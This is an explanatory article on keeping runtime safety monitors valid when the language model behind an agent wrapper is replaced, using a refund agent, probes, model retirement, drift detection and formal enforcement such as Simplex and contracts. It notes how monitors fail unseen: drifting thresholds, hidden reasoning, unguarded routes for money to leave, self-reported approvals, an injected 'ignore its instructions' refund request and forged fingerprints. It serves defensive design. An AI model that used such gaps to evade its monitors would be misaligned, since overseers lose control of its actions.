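# Runtime safety monitors when the AI model underneath is replaced

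## Runtime monitors and the ways a model is replaced

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system while it runs and can affect a safety-relevant decision. In systems that run on large language models (LLMs), monitors usually sit in a wrapper, the software around the model through which its inputs, outputs and tool calls pass. The wrapper and the model often come from different companies and change at different speeds. A deployer may keep one wrapper for years and use it with several models. A swap is any replacement of the model behind an unchanged wrapper, and a frozen monitor is one whose rules, weights and threshold stay as they were. Keeping a frozen monitor after a swap is a problem because it was approved while observing the old model.

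### A refund agent and its monitors

An online shop might use a customer-service agent whose model reads a customer's message, looks up the order and may call `initiate_refund`, a tool that sends money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* describes nearly the same case, in which a customer tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The message has to pass two language-model classifiers, a moderation service and some simple rules (length limits, blocklists, pattern matching) before the refund function runs.

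A monitor in such a wrapper can read four things:

- **Tool calls.** A call to `initiate_refund` is a structured record with an order number and an amount, and a few lines of code can check it.
- **Text.** The customer's message and the agent's reply can go to a guard model, a separate model that labels them safe or unsafe.
- **Written reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a plan to pay a doubtful claim may show there first.
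- **Internal activations.** These are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them directly.

Not every deployer can get all four. A wrapper that executes the tools has access to the tool calls. Access to the reasoning depends on the host. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that Amazon's Bedrock service hid the reasoning trace of two models it hosts. Other services show only a summary of the reasoning, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) treats that summary as the one thing an outside auditor can work with. Reading activations normally requires control of the machine that runs the model, and it ties the monitor to that model. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that guardrails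 on text are easier to reuse across models, whereas a probe depends on how one particular checkpoint (one saved set of weights) represents its inputs.

A monitor can respond to what it reads by blocking the refund. It can also rewrite text, for instance by deleting another customer's address from a reply. It can escalate to a person, which OpenAI recommends for large refunds until confidence in the agent grows. Or it can switch to a fallback, a simpler or more trusted behaviour, such as a fixed form that records the claim for the morning shift. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also describes a milder kind of blocking, in which the check returns a faulty but recoverable plan for clarification.

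OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs guardrails alongside the agent by default and raises an exception when a check fails. This is adequate for a refund only if the wrapper holds the refund call until the checks have finished.

### Kinds of swap

"The model changed" can mean several things, and they differ in what they leave intact for a monitor to rely on.

| Swap | What changes | What a monitor may meet |
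|---|---|---|
| Compression | The precision or number of the weights | Slightly different activations and wording |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | Different refusals, style and activations |
| New release, same architecture | The weights, sometimes settings such as maximum input length | Different habits in reasoning and tool use as well |
| New release, new architecture | Layer count, activation size or vocabulary | Activations that an old probe cannot read at all |
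| Another vendor's model | Potentially everything, including the request format | Missing reasoning, or tool calls in another form |
| Hosted model changed behind a fixed name | Any of the above, or only the serving software | Any of the above, without warning |

The first two rows cover several kinds of update. Duan's tests include quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of extra matrices instead of all the weights. A deployer can keep those matrices separate, merge them into the model, or train them on top of an already quantized model (QLoRA). In all these cases the architecture and the tokenizer interface (the way text becomes input units) stay the same, so "layer 12" still refers to the same place in the network. An old probe can therefore run on the updated model without raising an error, though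 Duan found that fine-tuning often reduced its accuracy.

A deployer cannot tell from a new release's configuration file whether an existing probe still fits, because the weights may have changed a good deal even if the file has barely changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compares seven configuration fields, including layer count, activation size and vocabulary size, across eighteen update pairs. In eleven pairs, no field differs. Among the rest, two raise the maximum input from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and one enlarges the vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,768. No pair changes the layer count or the activation size.

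### Pinned versions and retirement dates

The obvious solution is never to change the model. Vendors offer dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, alongside undated names, such as `gpt-5`. A wrapper that requests a dated snapshot stays on that version until the vendor shuts it down.

OpenAI has set December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for that GPT-5 snapshot, sixteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Actual notice can be shorter than six months. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would end on January 14, 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*. It announced on September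 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Requests to a retired model fail. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they operate, so the same model can become unavailable on the two clouds at different times.

Undated names do not solve the problem. In a developer-forum thread, *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after its dated snapshot ended, and which model it would then point to. In its current list, OpenAI retires the name and the snapshot together.

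OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can keep it indefinitely. Most users of hosted models, though, have two to six months to prepare for a scheduled replacement.

Replacing the model can also break the wrapper in small ways. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that set `temperature`, which controls sampling randomness, to anything but its default, and the company's October 2026 API version removes the parameter. A test suite that relied on a low temperature for repeatable answers needs rewriting before it can compare the old and new models.

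The monitor cannot always stay unchanged either. The safety classifier in OpenAI's agent guide is itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. OpenAI will shut down that model and its fine-tuned versions on January 14, 2027, and from January 6 even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. A team that copied the guide's design will have to replace the monitor too.

### Changes behind a fixed name

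The best-known early evidence that a familiar service can change its behaviour comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, with an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite, so the drop reflects a changed default answer at least as much as lost arithmetic. The change in reply length matters more for monitoring. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4 because the June version ignored the instruction to show its steps, so a monitor that relied on reading those steps would have had no input.

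That study compared two labelled snapshots, so it does not show a model changing unannounced under the same label. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its first output token. These probabilities vary between requests even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over adjacent 24-sample windows and reports only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual variation. It found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. None was among the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one, Nebius, replied that it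 makes changes regularly. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new server software. It also has limited reach, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it needs.

The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detects changes to a model by tracking its first output token on inputs where two candidate tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model nearly always gives the same first token, but on a tied input it alternates between two. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing. Using five such inputs per endpoint, with three samples of each per day, Chauvin and colleagues found persistent changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. The public explanation for one of the eight is that the provider Together AI had redirected requests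 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. Hourly checks would cost about half a dollar per endpoint per year.

Deliberate substitution is harder to catch because the seller has a motive to hide it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. *KBF* (2026) checks for such cases by comparing the reseller's endpoint with the official one. A seller may also divert only part of the traffic. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each reply by how surprising it would be coming from the advertised model and counts the outliers. It first corrects for legitimate differences in configuration, which shift all the replies together. On 26 endpoints serving the advertised model, the false-alarm rate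 never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and a tenth of the traffic diverted, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. The other three all involved the previous release of the same model at the same size, which is a natural substitute for a provider to use, and in one of them detection was zero. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models. Fingerprints can also be forged. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites an attack that fine-tunes a weaker model to pass such audits.

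For the refund agent, an alarm from one of these tests is a good reason to measure the monitors again. The lack of an alarm is a weaker reason not to, and neither result shows how often the monitors now err.

### Error rates and thresholds

Many monitors give each item a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold that the deployer picks. At a given threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the monitor flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that it flags. Together, these two rates are the monitor's operating point.

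Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 honest requests and 100 fraudulent ones. The two columns below show invented counts from before and after the shop replaces the model. The new model raises every score by the same amount, and the threshold stays the same.

| | Total | Flagged before the swap | Flagged after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest requests | 10,000 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Fraudulent requests | 100 | 90 | 99 |
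| False-positive rate | | 1% | 15% |
| True-positive rate | | 90% | 99% |

Before the swap, a reviewer found fraud in nearly half of the flagged cases. Afterwards, the share was about one in sixteen, and the queue was eight times as long.

A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows none of this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC is identical in both columns. Shire and Kim write that AUROC "reads no threshold". It can help show whether a detector still distinguishes harmful items from benign ones, but it can't be used to estimate the size of tomorrow's review queue.

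### Three senses in which a monitor persists

When a vendor or an engineer says that the safety monitor persists through a model update, the claim could be any of three.

The weakest claim is that the monitor still runs, meaning that the process starts, it returns verdicts and the dashboard is green. A deployer can confirm this within minutes of a swap.

A stronger claim is that the monitor still receives the evidence it needs. If the refund agent moves to a host that hides its reasoning, a reasoning monitor may keep running but flag nothing because the field it reads is empty. The four-character answers of June 2023 would also have left a reasoning monitor with nothing to check. To confirm that the evidence arrives, someone has to trace a known case from the model's behaviour to the monitor's input.

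The strongest claim is that the monitor still has the error rates it had when it was approved, and only measurement on the updated system can support it. Shire and Kim tested a probe with its threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts. After one public model update, it flagged 15% of them. The probe ran normally and received activations of the right size from the right layer, so it would have passed both weaker tests.

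## What a wrapper can enforce on any model

Some monitors avoid the failure that Shire and Kim measured because their guarantees don't depend on how the model behaves. For example, the shop's wrapper can refuse any call to `initiate_refund` unless a staff approval for that order is on file. This rule works the same way whichever model is underneath, and it has no threshold that could drift. Only some requirements can be enforced this way, and computer security researchers worked out which ones well before anyone deployed a language model.

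### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system access checks belong to this class. Such a monitor has only the steps so far to go on. It has no information about what the program will do later, or about what it would have done with a different input. Schneider derived three conditions that any rule must meet if a monitor of this kind is to enforce it:

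- The rule judges each run on its own, without reference to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that something will make up for it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, which means that any violation shows up within a finite stretch of behaviour and nothing that happens later can undo it.

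"No refund without approval" is a safety property. Schneider writes such rules as small state machines, and this one needs two states per order. An order starts as unapproved, and a staff approval moves it to approved. The wrapper accepts a refund call only in the approved state and then returns the order to unapproved, so each approval covers one payment. The machine has no transition for a refund call on an unapproved order, so the wrapper refuses it. Refusing one call is gentler than stopping the whole program, but Schneider does not consider replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one materially different.

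"Every customer eventually gets an answer" fails the test because an answer could always come later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Halting the agent would also guarantee that no answer ever came. Schneider discusses the same problem for access to shared resources, and notes that adding a maximum waiting time turns the requirement into a safety property. "Every customer gets an answer within 24 hours" is violated once a customer has waited 24 hours without one. A halting monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the agent is stopped. Schneider's result is that halting monitors can enforce only safety properties, and this example shows that they can't enforce all of them.

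A monitor also can't enforce requirements that compare several runs, because it sees only one run at a time. Suppose the shop keeps a fraud watchlist, and the agent's replies must not reveal who is on it. If only listed customers are told "We need two more days to check", that reply reveals that they are on the list. If every customer gets the same reply, it reveals nothing, and a single conversation doesn't show which is the case. Such requirements are called hyperproperties. "Fewer than 1% of honest customers meet a refusal" also depends on many runs, so a monitor can't enforce its own error rates, and someone has to measure them.

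The usual workaround is to enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the deployer wants. For example, the wrapper could never give the model the watchlist, so no reply could leak it, but then the agent couldn't use the list for legitimate checks either. Schneider observes that the strictest possible rule forbids every run.

Replacing the model changes which runs the agent tends to produce, but a safety property applies to each run separately, so the wrapper's check still works on runs that the old model would never have generated. Two halting monitors in sequence enforce both of their rules, so a deployer can add a spending limit without weakening the approval rule.

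### Monitors that edit actions

Real wrappers do more than halt a run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analysed monitors called edit automata, which can also suppress or insert actions. They require such a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Transparency is needed because a monitor that deleted every action would often be sound.

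Editing helps with rules that a run can break temporarily. Suppose every refund needs a matching entry in the shop's ledger. The run breaks this rule between the payment and the entry, which is normally the next step. A monitor that halts at the payment stops runs that would have complied. One that lets the payment through risks a crash before the entry, which would leave the refund unrecorded. An editing monitor can withhold the payment until the entry arrives and then release both. Ligatti and colleagues proved that monitors with this power can enforce strictly more than safety properties, including some liveness properties (requirements that something good eventually happens).

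In their model, the monitor edits a sequence of the program's intended actions that is given in advance. But an agent usually waits for the result of each tool call before it chooses the next one. If the refund agent writes the ledger entry only after it receives a payment confirmation, the monitor waits for the entry while the agent waits for the confirmation. To break this deadlock, the monitor would have to fake a confirmation, or the shop would have to reorder the steps.

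*Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) raises the same difficulty for systems that must respond at every step, where delaying or suppressing actions is often infeasible. It describes enforcement monitors as fundamentally limited to safety properties. This conflicts with the 2005 proof as a general statement, but it is a fair description of a wrapper that can't delay or suppress actions.

An editing monitor could even handle the unanswered customer by sending a stock reply at the end of the day. This would technically satisfy the rule, but a useful answer would still have to come from the model.

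### Switching to a trusted fallback

For a machine in motion, halting can be dangerous in itself. Control engineers use the Simplex architecture, which hands control to something simpler instead. It has three parts:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe
- a trusted fallback, a plainer controller with a proof that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in time
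- a decision module, also trusted, which checks each command and determines which controller is in charge

The hard part is switching to the fallback in time. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Neural Simplex Architecture* with a ground rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The fallback can prevent a collision only if it takes over while this stopping distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The states that meet this condition make up the fallback's recoverable region.

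Suppose the rover can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At 4 metres per second it needs 4 metres to stop, so a wall 5 metres ahead leaves enough room. The untrusted controller then commands more speed. One step later the rover would be moving at 4.4 metres per second with the wall 4.6 metres away, and it would need 4.84 metres to stop. The decision module therefore has to switch to the fallback before this command takes effect, while the rover can still stop in time. At every step, the module predicts the state that the proposed command would produce and passes the command on only if that state lies inside the recoverable region. In the traditional design, once the fallback takes over, it keeps control permanently.

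The routine uses no information about how the untrusted controller works internally, so engineers can replace that controller and keep the rest. Neural Simplex retrains its neural controller while the system runs. When the fallback takes over, the neural controller keeps proposing commands, which the system does not execute, and a training module penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. One version returns control to the neural controller when a simulation predicts no new emergency in the near future. Retraining in effect replaces the controller while leaving the monitor unchanged, and the safety argument still holds because the decision module checks the retrained controller's commands just as strictly.

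Phan and colleagues also compared two ways of training a controller to balance a pole. In one, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable action, and the controller learned from the replacement. These controllers still produced unrecoverable actions in every test run, from 1,000 starting positions. In the other, the controller was penalized for its own unrecoverable actions, and it produced no such actions in testing. Both results held for two different learning algorithms. Safe operation with a corrective wrapper is therefore weak evidence that a controller would be safe without one.

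### Checking the fallback as the system runs

Simplex moves the burden of proof from the clever controller to the simple one, and that proof can still be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop it (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computer-controlled machines). In their version both controllers may be faulty, and only the decision module needs to be correct. Each step goes as follows:

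1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a full plan, which starts with that command and ends in a manoeuvre that the machine could keep up for ever, such as standing still or flying in a circle.
3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If sensors or movements are uncertain, it computes all the states that the plan could lead to.
4. If the plan is safe throughout, the decision module stores it and executes the first command.
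5. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the decision module discards it and executes the next command of the plan it already had.

The proof is a short induction. The system starts with a stored safe plan. At every step it either continues that plan or replaces it with another safe one, so it always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers produce.

A decision module could meet this standard by rejecting every proposal, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the untrusted controller keeps full control. That controller must always propose commands the system can recover from, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every such plan. These conditions, unlike those for safety, depend on the untrusted controller. A replacement controller can't make the system unsafe, but it may propose so many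 bad commands that the system spends its time on backup plans and gets little done.

Both case studies are simulations. In one, robots cross a circle to reach the opposite side. In a run with twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart; the required minimum was 1.7. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller itself produced crossing paths, but the plan stored one step earlier kept the robots apart.

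The other case study uses F-16 aircraft that fly towards a common centre and must stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The backup controller consists of neural networks that compress an existing collision-avoidance system. Its designers intended it for two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues deliberately used it with more.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, original system | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
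|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe. The smaller distance is the better result because Black-Box Simplex changed the aircraft's paths only as much as the limit required, while the original system pushed them far off course.

The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the vehicles move. For the robots, the decision module could take sensor noise or small disturbances into account in about two milliseconds. For the aircraft, it ran plain simulations of a published F-16 model, so the guarantee doesn't cover any difference between that model and a real aircraft.

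### Shields and learned guardrails

A shield corrects individual actions and leaves the main controller in charge. Its designers write the rule in a formal logic, and an algorithm works out in advance how to correct actions that would lead to a violation. Fisman and Sudit describe shields as enforcement without delays or skipped steps. This method requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, at least as far as safety is concerned. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the environments of language-model agents don't meet this requirement. The shop probably can't meet it, since nobody knows in advance what an angry customer will do after each possible reply.

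Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), try to learn the missing knowledge from simulations. Their guardrail starts from a margin, a number that is negative when the system has failed. For a shopping agent with a budget, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is then

*V* = max over policies ( min over time of the margin ),

which is the worst margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best from now on. A negative value means that failure is already unavoidable. The guardrail estimates this quantity for each action the agent proposes and, if the result isn't positive, substitutes an action of its own. The same training produces both the alarm and the recovery, so that the alarm comes while recovery is still possible.

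Pandya and colleagues call their guardrail model-agnostic, and it runs without access to the agent's weights. They tested a single guardrail, a fine-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters, on three Llama agents with one, three and eight billion parameters. In a simulated driving task, it gave all three agents a higher success rate than the competing guardrails did. A retrained version of Llama Guard, a well-known guard model, had fewer failures, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which isn't possible in a real car.

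The other numbers show how far this is from a guarantee:

- Steering alone in the driving task, the guardrail reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with access to the true positions failed in 13.2%.
- It recognised only 56% of the actions from which it would have been unable to recover, because it overestimated its own ability to rescue the situation.
- In the shopping task, it kept the cart within a $50 budget in seven of eight trials. GPT-4o did equally well with no special training, and an unguarded Llama agent managed five. Eight trials are too few to rank them.
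- As an adviser to a simulated human driver, it cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. In both cases the guardrail received the correct steering action in its prompt and only had to put it persuasively.

"Works with any model" can therefore refer to a proven guarantee or just to a plug-in design. Black-Box Simplex has a theorem that covers every possible output of the controller. The learned guardrail has the same plug-in design, but it was tested on only three models from one family in a toy driving task, so a deployer would have to test it again with any other model. The guardrail also depends on a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is missing in many areas where agents work.

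### A guarantee that survives a swap

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex-style layer around the large models that now help to run vehicles and robots. The same reasoning could cover a software agent if four premises hold:

1. Every effect that matters passes through the wrapper.
2. Any violation shows in a finite stretch of the run.
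3. The monitor's predicates, the yes-or-no facts that it checks, describe the world correctly.
4. A safe action is always available.

Given these premises, the wrapper can prevent every violation by checking each step before it takes effect and substituting the safe action where necessary. This holds for any model, since none of the premises concerns the model's behavior. The danger is that a premise may have been false all along without causing trouble, because the old model never happened to do anything that exposed the error.

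A wrapper can enforce its rules only on effects that pass through it. The refund rule applies to one function. If the agent can also issue store credit, or control a browser logged in to the payment provider, money can leave by a route the rule doesn't cover. The old model may never have tried such a route, but a new model that is better at getting around obstacles might, and the monitor would record no violations. A software fault can also open a route by accident. The shop can close most of these routes by keeping the payment credentials in the wrapper, out of the model's reach.

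A model's words are harder to contain than its tool calls. If the model writes "Your refund has gone through", a customer may act on it, but a wrapper that checks only tool calls will not check the claim. In open-ended language work, such as tutoring or drafting legal letters, the text is the whole effect. The text passes through the wrapper, but rules about tool calls don't apply to it.

The shop has to decide where a run starts and ends before it can check that refund violations show in a finite stretch. If the limit is $500 per customer per month, a monitor that restarts with each conversation will miss a customer who collects $200 in each of four chats that month. This problem may appear only after the model is replaced, if the old model discouraged repeat claims and the new one pays them. The wrapper can catch it by keeping a running total across conversations. Much language work has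 no such fix. Checking "the tutor doesn't talk down to weaker students" requires comparing conversations with one another, and "the student eventually understands fractions" is never violated at any particular moment.

A wrapper needs correct predicates, and this is the requirement that most easily comes to depend on the model. "Approved" is reliable if it comes from a staff system that the model can't write to. If the model fills in an `approved` field itself, the monitor is checking the model's own claim, and a new model may make that claim more readily. A member of staff may also approve refunds after reading a summary that the model wrote, and then the approval is only as reliable as the summary. Or the rule may require that the customer has returned the item. A warehouse scan confirms this independently of the model, unlike a model's reading of a customer's photograph. Zheng and colleagues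 recommend that components which interpret the world report their evidence and uncertainty, and return "unknown" when they can't tell. A wrapper could then refuse on "unknown", though it would refuse more often.

For open-ended text, evaluating the predicates requires judgement. No check like the warehouse scan can establish whether a reply is misleading or a chemistry question is innocent. A monitor can only estimate the answer, usually with another model, and its error rates may change with the text it receives.

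The refund agent can usually take a safe action. It can leave the money where it is and record the claim for the morning shift, though the customer has to wait. But stopping is safe only at certain points. If the agent is exchanging a pair of shoes and the wrapper blocks the new order after the agent has cancelled the old one, the customer is left with neither. Black-Box Simplex suggests that the wrapper should have a plan for completing or reversing the exchange before it allows the first step. Programmers do something similar when they group database changes so that either all of them happen or none do.

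In open-ended conversation there may be no safe action to store. If someone describes an overdose and asks what to do, a refusal, a wrong answer or a long wait for a human may all do harm. A standard message with an emergency number is probably the best fallback, but nobody can prove that it keeps the person safe the way braking keeps the rover from the wall. Pandya and colleagues make the same objection to guardrails that can only refuse, citing an agent that declines to steer a car heading for an obstacle.

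So the argument holds for a narrow but valuable set of rules, such as approvals, spending limits and access to particular records. A deployer can check each premise for each rule without running the new model. However, checking whether the agent still gets its work done under those rules requires a trial with the new model, for instance by counting how often the wrapper refuses its calls.

### Another model as the fallback

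Where no fixed response is good enough, a wrapper can pass a flagged conversation to a second model, perhaps an older or more cautious one. This resembles Simplex, with an untrusted controller, a decision and a fallback, but it lacks most of what allows Simplex to guarantee safety. A classifier usually makes the decision, and it misses some harmful requests. Nobody has established the second model's recoverable region, which is the set of points in a conversation from which it can reach a safe end. The second model may also take over after the first has already given bad advice.

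Black-Box Simplex shows that an unproved fallback can be acceptable, but only because a correct decision module checks each of the fallback's plans before relying on it. No equivalent check exists for a paragraph of medical advice. A second model used as a fallback can still reduce harm, but the deployer would have to measure by how much. The deployer also needs a plan for replacing the fallback model, because a hosted one has a retirement date too.

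The rules on tool calls still apply in this arrangement. If the refund rule is enforced between both models and the payment system, it applies to whichever model is answering.

### Whether one layer of enforcement is enough

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can make an agent safe, because the relevant facts become available at different times. The plan should be checked against the user's intentions and the applicable policies before the agent acts. Checking whether the surroundings permit the plan requires observations during execution, and checking whether the movement stays safe requires a trajectory, which doesn't exist until the machine is moving. Their running example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The plan may be acceptable, but one room turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure, and a resident steps into the corridor while the robot is moving.

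Bensalem and colleagues state as a proposition that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages either fails to certify something or rebuilds the three stages inside one component. The second option makes the claim hard to refute. If one program checked the refund policy when the request arrived, the order status just before payment, and the transferred amount during payment, they would count it as three layers in one component. They also cite a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents reached a safety score of 60%, though they accept that such results are consistent with their argument and do not prove it.

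The proposition also fits robots better than shops, because a refund agent has no control loop and its last stage may only need to compare two amounts. But timing still matters for a refund agent. An approval may be out of date five minutes later if the customer's bank has meanwhile reversed the original charge, and a wrapper that checks only the request will then pay the customer twice. The case for separate layers is that an auditor can test each one on its own.

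Layers that work only most of the time are harder to combine than Schneider's halting monitors. For the care robot, Bensalem and colleagues assume, for illustration, that the three layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If nothing is known about how the failures overlap, we can conclude only that all three succeed with a probability of at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. If each layer removes some of the cases that would have defeated the next, the later two might succeed at rates of 0.94 and 0.96 on the cases that reach them, which would raise the overall probability to about 0.86. Those rates depend on the plans that the model produces. Bensalem and colleagues accept that replacing the model preserves the three-layer structure but requires fresh runs to re-estimate every probability.

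## Whether a contract can be written for a model's behaviour

A contract is a checkable statement of what a component must do, given explicit assumptions about its surroundings. Programmers have written contracts for ordinary software for decades. In design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer described in 1992, a routine has preconditions (what must be true before it runs), postconditions (what must be true when it finishes) and invariants (what stays true throughout).

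Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, adapts the three parts of a contract to agents. Preconditions become the evidence and authority that the agent needs before it acts. Postconditions become a set of acceptable outcomes, because an agent may properly settle a case in several ways, including by handing it to a person. Invariants become prohibitions that something outside the model enforces. Song keeps the contract in a document separate from the prompt and the model, so that a team can test a replacement against it when a vendor retires the model. Song proposes this as a way to organise the work and illustrates it with constructed examples, but reports no controlled experiment.

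Contracts for agents come in two kinds. A contract on actions can be checked on a single run, using what the wrapper can record: which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments. A contract on tendencies describes behaviour over many runs, for instance that the agent keeps to its rules in at least 95% of sessions. Song's method uses both. In an example about approving product reviews, code checks that the agent left the customer's text unaltered, and a model grades whether the agent's reasons are faithful to the review. The team then sets a pass rate over repeated trials.

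### Assumptions, guarantees and predicates

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give a precise form to contracts on actions. Theirs is an assume-guarantee contract, a triple (*V*, *A*, *G*):

- *V* is a set of predicates, yes-or-no facts that the monitor can compute from the session.
- *A* is the assumption, a formula about what the agent's surroundings must provide.
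- *G* is the guarantee, a formula about what the agent must do if the assumption holds.

A session satisfies the contract if the assumption *A* implies the guarantee *G*. For the refund agent, the assumption might be that the policy service returns valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that the agent pays refunds only within those authorisations. If the service returns invalid authorisations and the agent acts on them, the report attributes the fault to the service.

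The predicates come from a fixed vocabulary. They cover, for example, whether the agent is calling a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, how many times the agent has already called the tool, and what permissions the caller holds. Each is a deterministic function of the current event and the session record, evaluated without a model.

The formulas join these predicates with the temporal operators *always*, *eventually*, *next* and *until*. Xiao and colleagues use a version of temporal logic for runs that end, so the monitor can give a final verdict on *eventually* when the session closes. Their system, ContrAgent, translates each formula into a finite automaton, a small state machine like Schneider's.

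### The refund rule as an automaton

Xiao and colleagues use a refund rule with a limit of $42 as their worked example. Write *p* for "the staff system has returned an approval", *r* for "the agent calls the refund tool" and *m* for "the amount is at most $42". The guarantee is then

*G* = ( not *r* until *p* ) and always ( *r* implies *m* ).

In this logic, "until" also requires the approval to arrive eventually. A conversation about opening hours, with no approval and no refund, would therefore end as a violation. A shop would want the weaker form that Xiao and colleagues give elsewhere, which also accepts sessions without any refund:

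*G* = [ ( not *r* until *p* ) or always not *r* ] and always ( *r* implies *m* ).

The automaton for this version needs three states:

| State | Approval arrives | Refund of $42 or less | Refund above $42 | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Go to Approved | Go to Violated | Go to Violated | Stay |
| Approved | Stay | Stay | Go to Violated | Stay |
| Violated | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |

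The monitor compares the amount with $42 before the automaton moves, so the automaton receives only "true" or "false" and doesn't need a separate state for every possible amount.

Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp that cost $38. The agent looks up the order, and the automaton stays in Waiting. The agent requests approval, the staff system grants it, and the automaton moves to Approved. The agent then proposes a refund of $38. The automaton would stay in Approved, so the wrapper lets the call through.

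In a second session the agent looks up an order and gets approval in the same way, but then proposes a refund of $50. This call would take the automaton to Violated, so the wrapper rejects it before any money moves. ContrAgent removes the rejected call from its record, which leaves the automaton in Approved. It also sends the model a message with the name of the contract, a short explanation and, where possible, a permitted alternative. The agent can then propose a smaller refund or pass the case to a person. A contract can also specify that the wrapper redirects or escalates a bad call instead of blocking it.

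The rule has two gaps that a reader of the policy might miss. After one approval, the agent can pay any number of $42 refunds, and it can pay them to any account. The vocabulary has predicates to close both gaps, one that counts calls and one that compares an account number with the customer's, but someone has to include them in the rule.

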